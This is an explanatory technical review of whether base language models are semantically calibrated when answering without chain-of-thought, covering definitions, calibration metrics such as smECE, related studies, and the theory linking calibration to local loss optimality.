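# Are base language models semantically calibrated when they answer without chain-of-thought?

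## What does it mean for a language model to be semantically calibrated?

A language model is semantically calibrated when the frequency with which it gives an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a model answers the same question many times, and seven in ten of its replies name the same city. If the model is semantically calibrated, then across all questions with that level of agreement, the most common answer will be correct about seven times in ten. The calibration is called "semantic" because replies with the same meaning count as the same answer, even if they are worded differently.

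Language models write fluently whether or not the content is true, so a usable measure of their confidence would be useful. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and the result is a base model. Most people only use post-trained models, which are base models that developers have trained further to follow instructions or to earn reward. Pretraining teaches a model to predict tokens but does not separately teach it how sure to be of an answer, so it is not obvious that such a measure should exist.

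*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple and published at ICLR 2026, reports that base models are nonetheless mostly semantically calibrated when they answer directly, without written reasoning first. The meaning of this claim depends on several definitions.

### From tokens to answers

A program generates a reply by drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating until the reply ends. Before each draw, the program divides the model's raw scores for the tokens by a setting called temperature, τ, and then turns the results into probabilities. At temperature 1 the division changes nothing, so the sampled replies follow the model's own distribution. A lower temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, so the replies tend to agree with one another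 more. Nakkiran and colleagues sample at temperature 1 throughout.

*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) illustrates calibration with the standard example of a weather forecaster, who is perfectly calibrated if it rains on exactly 10% of the days given a 10% chance of rain. The idea also applies to multiple-choice questions. Each of the letters A to D is a single token and the letters are mutually exclusive, so the probability a model gives a letter is a forecast that can be scored against the answer key. Calibration of these forecasts is next-token calibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues cite strong evidence that base models typically have it.

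A free-form answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one string doesn't measure the model's confidence in the answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The model gives Paris as the answer with probability 0.9, though neither wording has a probability above 0.5. Length also affects a string's probability, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. "The capital of France is Paris" can therefore have a much lower probability than "Paris" even when the model is no less certain about the city.

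Nakkiran and colleagues deal with this through a collapsing function, B. It takes a question x and a response z and returns the class k to which the response belongs, written B_x(z) = k. When B groups responses by what they assert, each group is a semantic class. The answer distribution π_x then follows by addition:

π_x(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over every response z for which B_x(z) = k

The probability of the class "Paris" is the total probability of every string that amounts to answering "Paris". Nobody can list all those strings, so the researchers estimate the distribution by sampling 50 responses to each question and counting how many fall in each class.

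The way researchers build B affects the result. For mathematics problems with short or reasoned answers, Nakkiran and colleagues extract the final answer and compare strings. For trivia, they use a second language model to judge which answers are equivalent, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" are in one class. Kuhn and colleagues instead used a classifier that tests whether each of two replies implies the other, given the question. They checked it against 300 generations they had labelled by hand and found it 92.7% accurate on one trivia dataset and 95.5% accurate on a dataset of conversational questions.

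*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) shows one of the remaining errors, in which the clustering separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so registered uncertainty about a date where there was arguably none. A rule lowers the measured confidence if it splits answers too finely and raises it if it merges them too freely. Any measurement of semantic calibration therefore depends on the rule B, which is why Nakkiran and colleagues call the general property "B-calibration".

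### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Take the question about France again, with 50 sampled responses. Thirty-five give Paris in one wording or another, 10 give Rome and 5 give Berlin. The estimated answer distribution is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely class:

c(x) = max over k of π_x(k)

The confidence here is 35/50, or 0.7. Semantic accuracy, a(x), is 1 if the most likely class is the correct answer, as it is here, and 0 otherwise. The 15 responses that named Rome or Berlin lower the confidence but don't affect the accuracy, which depends only on the most likely class.

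Fifty draws give only an estimate of the probability, with a standard error of about 0.065 if the true value is 0.7. When two classes nearly tie, the estimate is also biased slightly upward, because the larger of two noisy shares tends to exceed the true value. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for a post-trained model and found that measured calibration improved with more samples, with the gains starting to level off after about 10.

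Was 0.7 the right confidence to have about France? Nothing about this one question can settle that. The top answer is either right or wrong, and a confidence of 0.7 is compatible with both. The test needs many questions. Collect a hundred on which the semantic confidence is 0.7. If the top answer is right on 70 of them, the model is calibrated at that level; if it is right on only 50, the model is overconfident, and if it is right on 95, underconfident. (A count of 66 or 74 would prove little, since chance alone moves the total by four or five.) Perfect confidence calibration requires the match at every level:

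E[a(x) | c(x) = c] = c, for every confidence c that occurs

The left-hand side is the average accuracy among questions with confidence c. The condition tests only the winning class, not whether 0.2 was the right probability for Rome. It also averages over a particular set of questions, so a model can satisfy it on general trivia and fail it on questions selected because people often get them wrong.

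Calibration differs from accuracy. If a model has a confidence of 0.2 in its top answer on each of a thousand obscure questions and gets 200 of them right, it is perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong 80% of the time. A model that gets 95% of questions right with a confidence of 0.6 on each is far more useful as a source of answers, but it is badly calibrated.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence will distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that has confidence 0.7 on every question and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Lamb and colleagues call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination, and stress that neither calibration nor discrimination implies the other. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer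 has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for no separation.

### Reliability diagrams and smECE

A reliability diagram plots a model's confidence on the horizontal axis and the observed share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. Where the curve is above the diagonal, the model is underconfident, meaning it is right more often than its confidence implies. Where the curve is below the diagonal, as at confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.5, the model is overconfident. The same model can be underconfident at some confidence levels and overconfident at others.

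The traditional way to draw the curve is to sort questions into bins by confidence and compute the accuracy in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance between the curve and the diagonal, weighted by the number of questions at each confidence. Błasiok and Nakkiran point out that the binned ECE depends heavily on the width of the bins, and that the ECE without bins can jump when confidences barely change. For example, suppose a model has confidence 0.5 on every question and gets half of them right, so its ECE is zero. If its confidence rises to 0.501 on only the questions it gets wrong, then every question at 0.5 is right and every question at 0.501 is wrong, and the ECE without bins jumps to about 0.5.

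Their replacement, the smooth calibration error (smECE), does away with bins. It takes the residual for each question, accuracy minus confidence, and spreads it over neighbouring confidence values with a bell-shaped weight, or kernel, K_σ, of width σ. It then adds up the absolute size of what is left:

smECE_σ = ∫ | E[ K_σ(t, c) · (a − c) ] | dt

Here t runs over the confidence scale from 0 to 1. A perfectly calibrated model scores zero. A model that has confidence 0.9 on every question and gets 70% of them right scores 0.2, so the score is roughly the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The score has no sign, so only the diagram can show whether the model is over- or underconfident. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) attributes the metric's good mathematical behaviour partly to smoothing residuals instead of outcomes, and warns against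 confusing it with a different kernel metric of the same name.

The original smECE sets σ automatically. Nakkiran and colleagues fix it at 0.05 so that their figures resemble those from a binned error with bins 0.05 wide. This weakens the guarantee somewhat, because gaps of opposite sign less than 0.05 apart can partly cancel. Still, for any σ, some adjustment would make the confidences perfectly calibrated while moving them by no more than smECE plus σ on average, or at most 0.08 when the measured error is 0.03.

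Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) argue in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that a low calibration error should be read alongside a reliability diagram. If all the confidences cluster near the model's overall accuracy, the error can be small even though the scores don't distinguish between questions.

### Other quantities called confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for several other measurements, and much of the disagreement in the literature comes from comparing unlike things.

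Verbalized confidence is the probability or degree of certainty that a model states in words, usually because a prompt asks for it after the answer. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true. To measure it, researchers show the model its answer, ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and read the token probabilities of the two letters. Semantic confidence comes from counting the model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly, so it requires neither prompt. A model's answer distribution could be well calibrated even if the percentages it writes are uninformative.

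Semantic entropy is a closer relative, since it starts from the same answer distribution. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it as a measure of how widely the distribution spreads across meanings:

SE(x) = −Σ π_x(k) log π_x(k), summed over the classes k

In their example with "Paris" and "It's Paris", the entropy over strings is 0.94 and the entropy over meanings is 0.33. For the 35, 10 and 5 responses above, semantic entropy is about 0.80. If all 15 dissenting responses had named Rome, it would have fallen to about 0.61, while semantic confidence would have stayed at 0.7, because confidence depends only on the peak of the distribution. Entropy is also not a probability, so it can't be compared with a frequency without some further conversion.

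Farquhar and colleagues evaluated semantic entropy by how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Across 30 combinations of task and post-trained model, its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for P(True). This is good evidence that semantic entropy detects errors better than those two methods, but these results don't test calibration. They also point out that the method cannot catch errors a model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all fifty samples, the semantic entropy is zero and the semantic confidence is 1.

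Müller and colleagues show that these measures can differ widely. They generated long answers to science and mathematics questions and applied four confidence measures to the same stored answers. Verbalized confidence and P(True) were mostly near the top of the scale and had little relation to correctness. A third measure, the product of per-token confidences, approached zero on long answers, whether right or wrong. Only answer consistency, the share of sampled responses that agree, rose and fell with accuracy. Their main comparison uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which could be high even for a uniformly overconfident measure, but they also publish calibration plots and ECE. The comparison covers only instruction-tuned and reasoning models, because the base models could not do the task, so it provides no direct evidence about base models. It does give good reason not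 to assume that a finding about one kind of confidence applies to another.

Even measures built from the same clusters of sampled answers can differ. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their semantic confidence matches "empirical semantic confidence", a measure that counts responses, which Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) defined in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*. The 2026 paper by Lamb and colleagues compares that measure with six alternatives, most of which weight each response by its length-corrected probability, and finds that they behave differently. It also reports that "base" models are poorly calibrated on two sets of questions that models must answer from memory. By "base" it means an instruction-tuned model that has not been recalibrated, which this report calls a post-trained model, so the result does not contradict Nakkiran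 and colleagues.

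## Do other studies of base models agree?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and post-trained models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, on four sets of questions. The models ranged in size from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model answered in a single word, in a full sentence, or after written reasoning. The researchers found reliably good calibration only in base models that answered in a word or a sentence.

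Other groups had already reported good calibration in large base models, but on multiple-choice questions. There is much less evidence on semantic calibration, and the closest studies either use a different score or test post-trained models.

### The multiple-choice evidence

An early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2021), found that the generative models T5, BART and GPT-2 had poorly calibrated probabilities on question answering. It measured confidence as the probability of one answer string divided by the total probability of a set of candidate strings. Much of the study used models already fine-tuned on question-answering data, so it is weak evidence about what pretraining alone produces.

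Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They labelled the answer options in the prompt with letters and measured the probability the model gave each letter. Their larger models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice and true/false questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included example questions with answers, but it got worse when the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above".

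The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. Müller and colleagues have since repeated and extended this test on open-weight models from five developers, including base models.

OpenAI's figure of 0.007 isn't directly comparable with a semantic calibration error, because OpenAI scored the probabilities of all four options and semantic confidence concerns only the top answer. Suppose a model gives its top option a probability of 0.9 and is right 70% of the time, and the other three options share the remaining probability and correct answers equally. The gap between probability and accuracy is 0.2 for the top option and about 0.07 for each of the others, so the average is 0.1, half the error for the top option alone.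 OpenAI's figure would still be very small if it were doubled.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, 2023) followed open models through pretraining and later stages of training. They reported that calibration generally improved with model size and longer pretraining.

These studies make it plausible that pretraining produces usable probabilities, and they agree with Nakkiran and colleagues. But the agreement is limited, because in a multiple-choice test the next token is the whole answer. A model could be well calibrated when it chooses a lettered option and still be badly calibrated when it has to name a city with no options listed.

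### Are larger models better calibrated?

Findings differ on whether calibration improves with model size. Kadavath et al. and Zhu et al. found better calibration in larger models. Nakkiran et al. report good calibration across their whole range of base models, with no clear improvement as the models grow.

The multiple-choice evidence is less uniform than this suggests. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) studied 15 models. The more accurate models' probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but accuracy did not correlate with calibration error. All 15 models were post-trained, so the result doesn't refute a size trend among base models.

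The answer format seems to me the sort of difference that could matter most, but it needs a concrete case.

 

Suppose a small model gives the letter A a probability of 50% whatever the question, and the correct option is equally often A, B, C or D. Its confidence is 50% but its accuracy is only 25%, so it is overconfident. The same model might be well calibrated when asked to name a capital city without being shown options. To answer by letter, a model must connect each letter with the option beside it, and larger models may do this more reliably. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration changes with the format, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

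A model's confidence can also fall lower on open-ended questions when it doesn't know the answer. If it is guessing at an obscure date, its guesses can spread over dozens of years, so its semantic confidence is low, as is its accuracy. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the top probability can't fall below 0.25, and any habitual preference for one letter pushes it higher. This difference would especially help the calibration of small models on open-ended questions, since they have to guess more often. It would not help where a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in every sample.

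The studies also cover different ranges of models. The small models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested have about as many parameters as those of 2022, but developers now train small models on far more text. If longer pretraining improves calibration, as Zhu and colleagues reported, a recent model with 0.5 billion parameters could be better calibrated than an older one of the same size. A trend across the older models might then partly reflect how thoroughly developers had trained them.

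Finally, the semantic measurement may be too coarse to show a small trend. Each confidence is estimated from 50 samples, and the smECE smooths over neighbouring confidence levels, so a fall in the true error from 0.02 to 0.01 would be hard to detect. Sampling also slightly inflates confidence when answers nearly tie, but this probably isn't hiding a trend. Near ties are more common at low confidence, so the inflation should make weaker models look more overconfident, unless they were underconfident to begin with.

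These explanations could all be true. Asking the same base models the same questions with and without lettered options would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the models.

### Tests closer to meaning

The 2025 workshop paper by Lamb and colleagues seems to be the closest precedent. They test semantic calibration in "both pre-trained and fine-tuned models", on questions with and without a supporting passage, and report that adjusting the temperature improves it. However, "pre-trained" may not mean a base model here, since in 2026 Lamb and colleagues also called their instruction-tuned models "pre-trained base LMs". The 2025 result is therefore uncertain evidence about base models, and the paper gives no clear calibration error for them at temperature 1.

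The 2026 paper does give errors for the three instruction-tuned models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers drew 10 answers to each of 2,000 test questions per dataset. TriviaQA and Natural Questions require the model to answer from memory, while SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer. The table gives the adaptive calibration error, which is computed over bins that each hold the same number of questions. Confidence is the share of sampled answers that agree. The last column adds the temperature the researchers fitted for each case.

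| Model and dataset | Error, labelled temperature 1 | Error, labelled temperature 0.5 | Error at fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 (at 1.26) |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 (at 2.00) |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 (at 1.38) |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 (at 1.80) |
| Qwen, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 (at 2.41) |
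| Qwen, SQuAD | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 (at 1.75) |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 (at 1.18) |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 (at 1.70) |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 (at 1.09) |

The paper may have swapped the first two column labels. Every fitted temperature is above 1, which suggests that the models were overconfident and needed flatter distributions. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 should then make them more overconfident, yet the column labelled 0.5 has much smaller errors on both sets of memory questions.

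Mistral's results on TriviaQA suggest the same thing. For five of the paper's other confidence measures, the fitted temperature is exactly 1.00, so the error at that temperature should match the error labelled temperature 1. But for four of the five, it almost exactly matches the error labelled temperature 0.5.

The errors at temperature 1 on the memory questions range from 0.062 to 0.319 if the labels are swapped, and from 0.175 to 0.487 if they are correct. Either way, Qwen is badly calibrated on Natural Questions, and fitting a single temperature removes at least half of its error.

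The low calibration errors on SQuAD are weak evidence that the models' confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The models are given the passage and answer about 95% of the questions correctly, so a model that is nearly always confident can have a low calibration error even if it is just as confident when it is wrong. For Qwen, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.67 at the two fixed temperatures.

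These numbers are not evidence for or against the finding about base models, but the method offers a simple way to check it. If a base model is already semantically calibrated at temperature 1, a temperature fitted this way should be close to 1 and reduce the error very little.

### The study of paraphrased questions

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Base, a base model, alongside its chat version. They wanted to know whether a model's uncertainty depends on a question's meaning or on its wording. For 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they sampled 12 answers per question, either all from one wording or divided among up to six paraphrases. If a single wording distorts the estimate of the model's uncertainty, dividing the samples among paraphrases should improve it.

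The researchers' uncertainty score measures how widely answers spread in a space where similar meanings lie close together. They used this score to predict which answers were wrong. The table gives the AUROC of those predictions as a percentage.

| Model and dataset | One wording, 12 samples | Six wordings, 2 samples each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Base, TriviaQA | 87.5 | 88.1 |
| Llama 2-Chat, TriviaQA | 79.2 | 83.6 |
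| Llama 2-Base, Natural Questions | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Llama 2-Chat, Natural Questions | 68.1 | 73.1 |

Paraphrasing helped the chat model by four or five points and the base model hardly at all. Cox and colleagues conclude that the base model "is well-calibrated at individual paraphrases".

In the terms used here, the data don't fully support that conclusion. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would make a calibrated model underconfident without changing its AUROC. The spread of a set of points also isn't a probability, and the study never compares it with how often the answers are correct. The researchers also sampled both Llama models at temperature 0.6 instead of 1, which makes the sampled answers agree more often.

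The study does show that the base model's uncertainty predicted its mistakes considerably better than the chat model's did. Both results come from one pair of small models that Meta released in 2023, so they may not carry over to newer model families.

The paper also estimates what share of the spread comes from differences between wordings. Averages over a few samples differ by chance, so with two wordings and six samples each, even a model unaffected by wording would show a share of about 17%. On TriviaQA the share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model; on Natural Questions the shares were 25.5% and 32.1%. The base model was thus less sensitive to wording than the chat model, but its shares were still well above 17%.

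Sensitivity to wording doesn't rule out semantic calibration. A model might have confidence 0.8 in its answer to one wording of a question and 0.6 in its answer to another, and still be right on 80% of the questions it answers with confidence 0.8 and 60% of those it answers with confidence 0.6. But the confidence applies to a particular wording, so rephrasing the question may change it.

### A less favourable result from 2026

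*BaseCal* (2026) and similar methods start from the premise that base models are well calibrated. *BaseCal* uses signals from a base model to correct the confidence of a post-trained one. But base models aren't better calibrated in every comparison. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) evaluates 41 models on sorting users' messages by what the user wants, with no worked examples in the prompt. Of the eight base models in the study that have a comparable instruction-tuned version, five were better calibrated than that version and three were worse.

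The expected calibration errors for those three pairs show that the base models were not merely slightly behind:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.220 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.173 | 0.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.329 |

The study's method differs from that of Nakkiran and colleagues, so its result is not a failed replication. It uses an approximate confidence score for free text instead of the share of sampled answers that agree in meaning, and its task is to choose from a fixed set of categories. The lack of examples in the prompt may also put base models at a disadvantage, because they were not trained to follow a bare instruction. Kadavath and colleagues found that examples improved calibration, and Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that miscalibration tended to arise when the prompt contained few examples.

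This result limits how broadly the claim that base models are calibrated can apply. An error of 0.396 is large, and a developer who used this score with a base model would get misleading confidences, regardless of how the model's answers were distributed under repeated sampling. There is also little support in these figures for a simple rule about size. The larger Qwen base model has a lower error than the smaller one, but the Llama base model is larger than both and has the highest error of the three.

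## Why would next-token training produce calibration about meaning?

Pretraining scores a model on tokens, and nothing in the procedure marks "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues explain semantic calibration through the training loss. If a base model's confidence in its answers were systematically wrong, a simple change to its probabilities would lower its loss, and pretraining consists of making changes that lower the loss. They prove that such a change would exist, but they assume that pretraining would find it.

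### What miscalibration costs

The pretraining loss is cross-entropy. For each token of the true text, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. The token losses for a response y to a question x add up to −ln p(y | x), so the next-token loss also depends on the probability the model gave the complete response.

The probability of a complete response is the probability of its semantic class multiplied by the probability of that wording within the class. Suppose the true text is "It's Paris", which the model gives a probability of 0.2, and that all the ways of answering Paris have a combined probability of 0.7. The loss then splits into two parts:

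−ln 0.2 = −ln 0.7 − ln(0.2/0.7), or 1.61 = 0.36 + 1.25

The first part, 0.36, depends only on the total probability the model gives to Paris across all wordings. A model can therefore lower its token loss by giving better probabilities to answers, even if it gets no better at predicting how people phrase them.

Nakkiran and colleagues use the example of a model that is 70% confident on a group of questions and right on only 60% of them. They describe it in words, so the arithmetic below is not theirs. On every question in the group, multiply the probability of each response in the top class by the same factor, then divide all the probabilities by their new total so that they add up to 1 again. A factor of 0.643 brings the confidence down from 0.7 to 0.6. This factor is e^τ, with τ = −0.442. For the question about France, the change looks like this:

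| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.400 | 0.343 |
| "It's Paris" | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Rome, in any wording | 0.200 | 0.267 |
| Berlin, in any wording | 0.100 | 0.133 |

The three Paris wordings keep the same proportions to one another. On this question the change does harm, because Paris is correct and now has a lower probability. The loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.1542, here and on every other question where the top answer is right. Where the top answer is wrong, the correct answer gains probability and the loss falls by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.2877. The average saving over the group is

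0.4 × 0.2877 − 0.6 × 0.1542 = 0.0226 nats per question

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The top answer is right 60% of the time, so the factor that reduces the loss most is the one that brings that answer's predicted probability to 60%.

How much is 0.0226 nats? It raises the typical probability of the true response by about 2.3%. Smaller errors save far less. Write c for the confidence and g for the gap, confidence minus accuracy. A small adjustment τ changes the average loss by about τg + τ²c(1 − c)/2. The first term is the benefit of moving the confidence in the right direction, and the second is the cost of moving it too far. The best choice of τ is about −g/(c(1 − c)), which gives

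saving ≈ g² / (2c(1 − c))

For the example, the formula gives 0.0238, close to the exact 0.0226. For a gap of 0.02 at the same confidence, it gives only about 0.001. Correcting overconfidence of two percentage points would therefore barely reduce the loss on those questions, and would reduce the average loss over all the model's text even less, since other questions and text are unaffected. The argument therefore predicts only approximate calibration.

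The formula also implies that the same gap raises the loss more when confidence is near 0 or 1. At a confidence of 0.95, a gap of 0.02 raises the loss by about 0.004 nats, four times as much as at 0.7. If the loss keeps base models calibrated, they should tend to be closer to the diagonal at high confidence than in the middle of a reliability diagram.

### The equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality

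Nakkiran and colleagues generalise the example to a whole family of adjustments. A function τ assigns each confidence level a number between −1 and 1. It might assign −0.442 at a confidence of 0.7, a small positive number at 0.3, and zero elsewhere. The adjusted model multiplies the probability of every response in the top class by e^τ(c(x)) and then renormalises:

p̃(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) · e^τ(c(x)) if z is in the top class, and p̃(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) otherwise

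A model is locally loss-optimal for this family if no choice of τ lowers its average loss. By Theorem 7 in their paper, a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated under a collapsing function B if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for the corresponding family. This holds for any model, any B and any distribution of questions and true responses.

The word "locally" makes the condition much weaker than it may seem. A model could lower its loss much further by learning more capitals, but learning a capital is not one of the adjustments in the family. Each adjustment can only raise or lower the model's existing confidence, and must do so in the same way for all questions at the same confidence level. A small model that has learned few capitals can therefore satisfy the condition as well as a large one, which fits the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found across model sizes.

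The proof looks at how the loss changes as an adjustment is gradually switched on. Let L(ε) be the average loss when the adjustment is ετ, so that ε = 0 is the original model. Its slope at zero is

L′(0) = E[ τ(c(x)) · (c(x) − a(x)) ]

The slope is the average gap between confidence c(x) and accuracy a(x), weighted by the adjustment. In the example, the slope is 0.1τ, so a negative τ lowers the loss.

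Now suppose that no adjustment in the family lowers the loss. Then the slope can't be negative for any τ. The family also contains −τ, which reverses the sign of the slope, so the slope must be zero for every τ. This includes a τ that is zero everywhere except around a confidence of 0.7, so the average gap at 0.7 must be zero. The same reasoning applies elsewhere, so the average gap is zero at every confidence level, which is the definition of confidence calibration. Conversely, a calibrated model has a slope of zero for every τ. The loss is a convex function of ε, meaning that its curve never bends downwards, so it is lowest where the slope is zero, and no adjustment can improve on the original model.

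Nakkiran and colleagues use a definition called weighted calibration, from *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024), which is based on weighted averages of prediction errors like the one in L′(0). A model satisfies it if its prediction errors average to zero under every weighting in a chosen set. Weightings that depend only on the top confidence give confidence calibration. A much larger set gives full calibration, under which the 0.2 for Rome would also have to be right. The equivalence holds for full calibration too, but Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect base models to be fully calibrated, because with many possible answers there are too many adjustments to learn efficiently from samples.

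The theorem has two limits. It relates loss and calibration on the same distribution, so "right" means matching the true responses in that distribution, and the link might not hold on a test set of popular misconceptions. It also applies to groupings unrelated to meaning. If B sorted responses by whether they contain an odd or even number of letters, calibration under that rule would still be equivalent to local loss optimality. The theorem therefore can't explain by itself why models should be calibrated about meaning, and the explanation has to come from which adjustments a model can easily learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make an adjustment it has to track its prefix confidence, the probability that a partly written response will end in the top class. That may be easy when B groups responses by the capital city they name, but hard when B groups them by odd or even letter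 count.

Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so an approximate version of the theorem is more useful. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) had already proved one for yes-or-no outcomes in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They showed that simple adjustments could reduce a model's cross-entropy loss by at least twice the square of its calibration error. Their error measure is a relative of smECE that smooths differently. If the best such adjustment would reduce the loss by no more than 0.001 nats, the calibration error can't exceed about 0.022. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the bound to many classes.

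### Does pretraining find the easy improvements?

The theorem turns a question about calibration into one about training. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a base model is nearly locally loss-optimal for any family of adjustments that it can easily learn. They count adjustments as easy to learn if fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model, could teach the model the adjusted probabilities. They take the assumption from Błasiok and colleagues and suspect that it is older.

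Minimising a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues show this with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to estimate the probability of one of two classes. In their example, the points of one class are spread evenly from −3 to 1 on a line, and those of the other from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the two classes are equally likely, so the true probability of the second class is 0.5. Outside that range, a point's position determines its class. The fitted curve rises smoothly, so just below 1 it gives the second class a probability well above 0.5. A simple correction to the output would lower the loss, but logistic regression can't fit a curve of the corrected shape, however long it trains.

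Deep networks are more flexible, since a few extra layers can represent a simple correction. Błasiok and colleagues offer three reasons to think that well-trained networks have already made such corrections. If adding a layer and training further would noticeably reduce the loss on new data, the developers would probably have done so. If training implicitly balances loss against complexity, it should make any correction whose reduction in loss outweighs the added complexity. A simple correction may also be an easy step for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss. They call this last conjecture "informal and speculative".

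*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves something similar. If a network with k nodes (basic computing units) can detect a pattern in the errors of a much larger network with n nodes, joining the two gives a network of n + k + 2 nodes whose squared loss is lower by at least the square of the detected error. The lowest loss that networks of each size can reach is always between 0 and 1, so there are at most (k + 2)/α sizes at which adding k + 2 nodes lowers it by more than α. At every other size, a network with the lowest possible loss for its size has detectable errors of at most √α. With k = 100 and α = 0.01, there are at most 10,200 sizes where the loss falls by more than α, and at the others the detectable error is at most 0.1.

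The conclusion is multicalibration, which is stronger than ordinary calibration because it requires the model to be calibrated within every sufficiently large group that the small network can pick out. This matters because a model that is overconfident about arithmetic and underconfident about trivia could appear calibrated on a mixture of the two. Nakkiran and colleagues similarly extend their own argument to say that a model should be calibrated on each dataset separately if it can also easily tell which dataset a question comes from, and their four datasets are easy to tell apart.

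The proof only partly supports the assumption about pretraining. It concerns networks whose loss is close to the lowest possible for their size, and it doesn't show that gradient descent finds them. It also deals with yes-or-no outcomes and assumes unlimited data and computation. Błasiok and colleagues suggest in the multicalibration paper that language models may come closer to these conditions than other networks, since developers usually train them in a single pass through the data. Nearly every step uses new text, so training reduces the loss on text in general and not just on a fixed set of examples.

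Developers stop pretraining when the planned computation runs out, though further training would often lower the loss a little more. The argument therefore depends on the model learning to correct its confidence before then. This is plausible, because one correction helps on a great many questions, whereas memorising a date helps only where that date comes up. But each correction lowers the loss only slightly, and one that lowers it by 0.001 nats on one kind of question could easily come late.

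The theory also risks being circular, because a defender could explain away any miscalibrated base model by saying that the correction must have been hard to learn. The LoRA criterion reduces this risk by letting researchers measure how easily a model learns something without looking at its calibration.

### A related argument about hallucination

Researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech use nearly the same reasoning to explain why base models make false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, take all the responses to which a model gives more than a certain probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor s and renormalise. At s = 1, where nothing has changed, the slope of the cross-entropy loss has the magnitude

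δ = | p̂(A) − p(A) |

A is the set of responses above the threshold, p̂(A) is how often the model produces a response from that set, and p(A) is how often such a response occurs in the training distribution. If the two frequencies differ, some other value of s would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues conclude that δ should be small after pretraining if the model can approximate the rescaling and training reaches a local optimum. Nakkiran and colleagues rely on much the same assumption.

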